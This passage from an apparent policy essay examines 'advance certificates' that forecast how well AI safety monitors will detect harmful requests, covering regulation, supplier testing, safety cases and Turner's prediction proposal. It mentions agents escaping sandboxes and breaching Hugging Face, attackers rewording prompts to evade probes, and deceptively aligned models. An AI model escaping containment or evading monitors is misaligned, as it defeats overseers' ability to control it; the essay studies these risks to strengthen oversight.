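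The UK AI Security Institute tests some models before release, but only under voluntary agreements. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the institute disclosed in September that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The next month, Britain's AI minister said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but he would not promise that its access was permanent.

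An outside reviewer also needs a published standard. In June 2026, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued that the US government had in effect begun to approve frontier models before release, even though no one, including the government, knew the requirements. If that is right, a developer could still record a prediction, but it could not choose a pass mark that would satisfy the government.

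### Replacing another safeguard

Monitoring takes enough computation that a deployer will want to know whether one monitor can do some of another's work. OpenAI's system adds an estimated 20% to the computation it monitors, according to Help Net Security. Suppose the hypothetical deployer runs its slower classifier on all of its million daily requests, and the classifier catches 90% of the thousand harmful ones. If the deployer ran it only on requests the probe flagged, the classifier would process about 10,800 a day.

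The table shows how many of the thousand harmful requests the deployer would catch if the probe meets its certificate, and how many if it detects only 60%. These counts assume that the two monitors' errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Probe detects 80% | Probe detects 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier reads everything, no probe | 900 | 900 |
| Classifier reads everything, and the probe can also raise alarms | 980 | 960 |
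| Classifier reads only what the probe flags | 720 | 540 |

An error of 20 points in the certificate leads to 20 more missed harmful requests a day when the probe is an extra safeguard, and 180 more when it decides what the classifier sees. The same certificate can therefore be accurate enough to justify adding a probe but not cutting back the classifier. A reviewer would have to test the probe and classifier together, because these figures change if both miss the same requests. The reviewer also shouldn't belong to the team that saves money from the change.

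OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards, including monitors and sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain a model), to reduce its dependence on any one of them. It cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason not to trust sandboxes alone. During training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more heavily on sandboxes and monitoring.

There is still little evidence that OpenAI's monitors could take on more of this work. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that in a simulation of the July incident, the upgraded system would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the incident looked like when it upgraded the system. The monitors' detection of a new escape in September, within 15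 minutes, is better evidence. However, one success in one attempt only shows at 95% confidence that the detection rate is above 5%. Incidents the monitors miss are also less likely to become known, so known incidents can't give a fair estimate of the rate.

### Accepting a supplier's claim

Many deployers will buy a monitor, or rent a model that comes with one. At a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a participant asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) records this and many similar complaints.

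A buyer can expose a badly overstated certificate with a small test. Suppose a supplier claims 80% detection, and the buyer sends the monitor 100 harmful requests of the kind the certificate covers. A monitor that detects 80% would catch 72 or fewer only about 3% of the time, while one that detects 60% would almost certainly catch 72 or fewer. The buyer can also send 1,000 harmless requests, and 16 or more alarms would cast serious doubt on a claimed false-alarm rate of 1%. The supplier needed 2,000 harmful requests to establish its claim, because showing that a rate is high enough takes far more cases than exposing a large error.

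The buyer only counts alarms, so it doesn't need access to the activations. It should mix the test requests into ordinary traffic, because a supplier who recognises them could lower the alarm threshold for that account. The result applies only to the version tested, so the contract should also require the supplier to announce every update.

### What present rules require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers can show that they comply by following the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model through its programming interface or other technical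 means, including its source code. The Act doesn't mention activations, but "other technical means" seems broad enough to include them.

The Code does call for one kind of forecast, an estimate of when a developer will have a model that reaches a higher tier of risk than its existing ones. It gives monitoring and filtering of a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard, but does not ask developers to predict how well safeguards will work. When a developer releases a model, it has to report why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. The assumptions and expiry date of an advance certificate would fit well in this report.

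California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) published its own in May to explain how its practices fit with this law and the EU Code. The framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and some internal uses where a model might circumvent oversight. Two other California bills, introduced in 2025, dealt with certification and auditing. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. As introduced, neither bill required a forecast of a monitor's performance.

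Six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI presents its four embedded evaluators as a way to meet its commitments under the accord. An external auditor could examine an advance certificate, but the reported terms do not include a commitment to write one.

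None of these rules requires a prediction about a monitor or gives one legal weight. The available methods also fall short of what monitoring rules require. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) contrasts the AI Act's duty to monitor high-risk systems after release with NIST's finding that no validated methods or agreed metrics exist for doing so. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that regulators assume an infrastructure for monitoring AI agents that does not exist in mature form.

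NIST's findings come from 87 papers and three workshops. Workshop participants wanted standards for judging monitoring, and they were often unsure what to measure or what to do after finding an anomaly. One said that people ignore uncertainty in monitoring results altogether. Standards for measuring a monitor's performance will almost certainly have to come before standards for predicting it. Without such standards, each developer has to define its own test for a certificate and persuade outsiders that the test is fair.

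Industry may set standards before the law does. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to TheZvi. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It also proposed that the criteria for passing the first threshold focus on monitorability, and that the thresholds be set partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for developers to agree on the monitoring improvements needed at each threshold, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

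Such a rule would create a need for advance certificates, because the model beyond the threshold doesn't exist when the developer asks to proceed. Any claim about monitoring it has to be a forecast from smaller or earlier models. Developers can't base that forecast on perplexity, which kept improving in the Pythia model that lost its signal.

### A fragment of a safety case

The hypothetical deployer might write the following fragment before releasing its model with the probe and the slower classifier in sequence.

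| Part | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Until 31 March 2027, reviewers will read at least 70% of harmful English requests. | The premises below, since 80% of 90% is 72% |
| Premise 1 | The probe detects at least 80% of harmful requests with at most 1% false alarms. | At most 364 misses in 2,000 harmful requests and 80 false alarms in 10,000 harmless ones |
| Premise 2 | The classifier keeps at least 90% of the harmful requests that the probe flags. | A test on harmful requests that the probe has flagged |
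| Premise 3 | Reviewers read every request that both monitors flag. | Staff for 1,000 alarms a day, with about 820 expected |
| Premise 4 | The weights, system prompt and number format do not change. | An automatic check that suspends the certificate after any change |
| Premise 5 (weakest) | Harmful requests in use resemble those in the tests. | A comparison with harmful requests found in recent traffic, and attempts by testers to evade the probe |

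Premise 5 is the weakest because it concerns requests that nobody has written yet, and some of the people writing them will be trying to evade the probe. Suppose attackers find a new wording that the probe detects only 30% of the time. When more than about 4% of harmful requests use it, the two monitors together catch less than 70%, and the claim is false. The deployer could lower the claim to 60%, which would remain true until about a quarter of harmful requests used the new wording. It could also make the certificate expire sooner or read more of the unflagged traffic.

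Before the deployer trains the probe, premise 1 would have to contain the predicted detection rate with its range instead, along with a promise not to release the model unless the probe passes the test. This is enough to justify paying for labels, because no user depends on the probe yet, but not enough to justify a release.

A list of premises can also omit an important one. TheZvi raises this concern about OpenAI's guidelines, under which developers are meant to account for the remaining risks by listing them. TheZvi doubts that this would produce an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, even if OpenAI followed the guidelines fully. Nothing in the deployer's fragment shows that its definition of "harmful" covers everything that could do serious damage. The writer of a dissent report should look for missing premises like this one as well as weak ones.

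### The case for advance certificates

The best argument for certificates is that they commit a developer to a pass mark before it knows how much it will lose by failing. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". A developer in that position has a strong reason to decide that a disappointing result is acceptable, but that is harder if it has already published the pass mark. If its rivals have adopted the same pass mark, the developer also loses less by waiting.

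Certificates would also make claims easier to compare. Suppose one developer reports 85% detection at a 5% false-alarm rate and another reports 75% at 1%. Under the bell-curve assumption, the first developer's monitor would detect only 64% at a 1% false-alarm rate, so the second monitor is better at that rate. OpenAI argues in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* that international standards can create shared definitions of high-quality evidence. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly recommends developing standards in this area.

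But two certificates with the same format may rest on different tests. Rao and colleagues report that monitoring depends heavily on the use case, and that this hinders standard tools. A bank and a programming assistant can't use the same test set. A standard could still require both to report detection at the same false-alarm rate and to describe their data in the same way. It could also provide a shared set of test requests for dangers that concern everyone, such as help with weapons.

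Audits could also become cheaper, because an auditor with a precise claim can look for evidence against it instead of evaluating the whole system. The buyer's 100 test requests are an example. A regulator could check a random tenth of all certificates this way and examine the failures more closely. This only works if suppliers face a penalty for false claims. Otherwise, they could overstate every certificate and withdraw the few that fail.

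A reward for monitorability might also change which models developers build. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match the capability of a larger one that reasons briefly, and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computation. A developer who competes on price would normally choose the larger model, but the smaller one might be worth the extra cost if a customer or regulator required a minimum monitorability score. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, already recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect the readability of a model's reasoning. A certificate would give them a commercial reason to do so.

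The same reward could lead developers to train models for the score itself, so a certifier would have to keep at least one test that they don't train on.

### The case against, and some replies

Critics can object that a certificate would give false assurance. A probe that meets its requirement exactly still misses 200 harmful requests a day, or 73,000 a year, and doesn't detect other dangers. A busy official may see only that the model has a certified monitor. The deployer can reduce this risk by listing the expected number of misses next to the detection rate. That won't help readers who never look at the certificate, so regulators shouldn't let a certificate for one monitor replace a review of the whole system.

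A developer can also choose an easy test distribution. For example, a certificate based on the ordinary test data in Mishra and colleagues' study would have been accurate but would have hidden the probes' poor results on reworded prompts. To prevent this, an outside body could write some of the test requests and keep them secret until the developer has settled on the probe and its threshold. The prediction would then be less accurate, because the developer would know less about the test, but it would be made under conditions closer to actual use.

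Some auditors will never see the activations. They can measure a probe's detection and false alarms from outside, but they can't refit it, inspect its weights or investigate why it failed. Limited access can seriously hinder an audit. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective, and the team without access to training data failed. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, will analyse model internals, so it could check a probe much more directly than a buyer could.

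Even with access, Apollo is limited in what it can tell the public. According to TheZvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

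Developers who won't share their designs could still let someone verify a narrower claim. Redwood Research proposes this for opaque serial depth, roughly the amount of step-by-step computation a model can do without writing anything readable. Companies would disclose its distribution across their near-frontier models, including internal prototypes. Without seeing the architecture, an outside evaluator would verify the disclosure by interviewing employees and giving them a way to flag false statements. This method would suit facts that many employees know, such as whether the reward code ever received a model's reasoning, but not a detection rate, which someone has to measure.

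Claims go stale quickly because developers replace models so often. When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. One paper in NIST's review warns that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. Testing more often would have little effect on the statistics. Moving from four updates a year to twelve would lower the number of false alarms the deployer can allow in 10,000 harmless requests from 75 to 72. But harmful test requests also have to stay current and secret, and collecting them every month would be burdensome. A developer who can't keep up should let the certificate lapse and return to a safeguard that depends less on the probe, such as running the slower classifier on every request.

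Another objection is that acting on alarms takes work, which certificates don't remove. Srikumar and Nguyen compare AI monitoring with cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout. If a certificate states the false-alarm rate, a deployer can at least work out how many reviewers it will need before it switches the monitor on.

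### Turner's proposal

The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, made a far more demanding proposal in 2023. Before deploying a powerful model, its developers would have to predict the probabilities it assigns to the next token on a varied set of prompts. The government would supply new prompts for each attempt. The developers could not run the model, or use another AI to help unless they could predict its outputs to the same standard. The average error in the log-probabilities would have to stay below a fixed tolerance. If they predicted 4% for a token and the model gave it 5%, the error would be 0.22.

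Turner argued that nobody could make such fine-grained predictions without understanding the model well. The rule would also reward developers for building predictable models and for studying how models work. A developer who claimed to have changed a model only slightly could prove it by predicting the new version. The test would not depend on any particular theory of how AI becomes dangerous.

One objection is that nobody could pass the test. Turner conceded that passing would probably take serious effort even for a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters, so in practice the rule would ban new frontier models for a long time. He thought a long delay would be good, but he shared the worry that the test might remain impossible even for people who understood a model deeply. He considered starting with a looser tolerance and tightening it over time. If the tolerance were too loose, however,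 a developer might pass using simple statistics about which words tend to follow each other.

One could get the same delay more simply by limiting training compute. Turner replied that a fixed limit, such as 30 years, would be arbitrary, whereas his test would give developers a condition for resuming and a reason to work towards it. Another objection is that a developer might predict single tokens well and still not foresee what the model does over a long task. Turner thought this was unlikely but wanted to rule it out. He soon withdrew his claim that passing the test would be enough to justify deployment.

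He later stopped endorsing the proposal because he no longer believed that pretraining alone produces deceptively aligned models, which behave well only to hide other aims. That removes his main reason for blocking such models, but it doesn't affect his argument that accurate prediction requires understanding.

A regulator could apply a milder version to monitors and bar any model whose developer can't predict the monitor's detection rate to within five percentage points. Developers could sometimes meet this standard today, but a developer who correctly predicted that its monitor would detect only 10% of harmful requests would also pass. The regulator would have to add a minimum detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, and would then rely mostly on testing the finished monitor. Turner's argument about understanding is also much weaker for a probe, because the hypothetical deployer can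 predict its probe's detection rate from the geometry of the activations without knowing why the model represents harmful requests differently.
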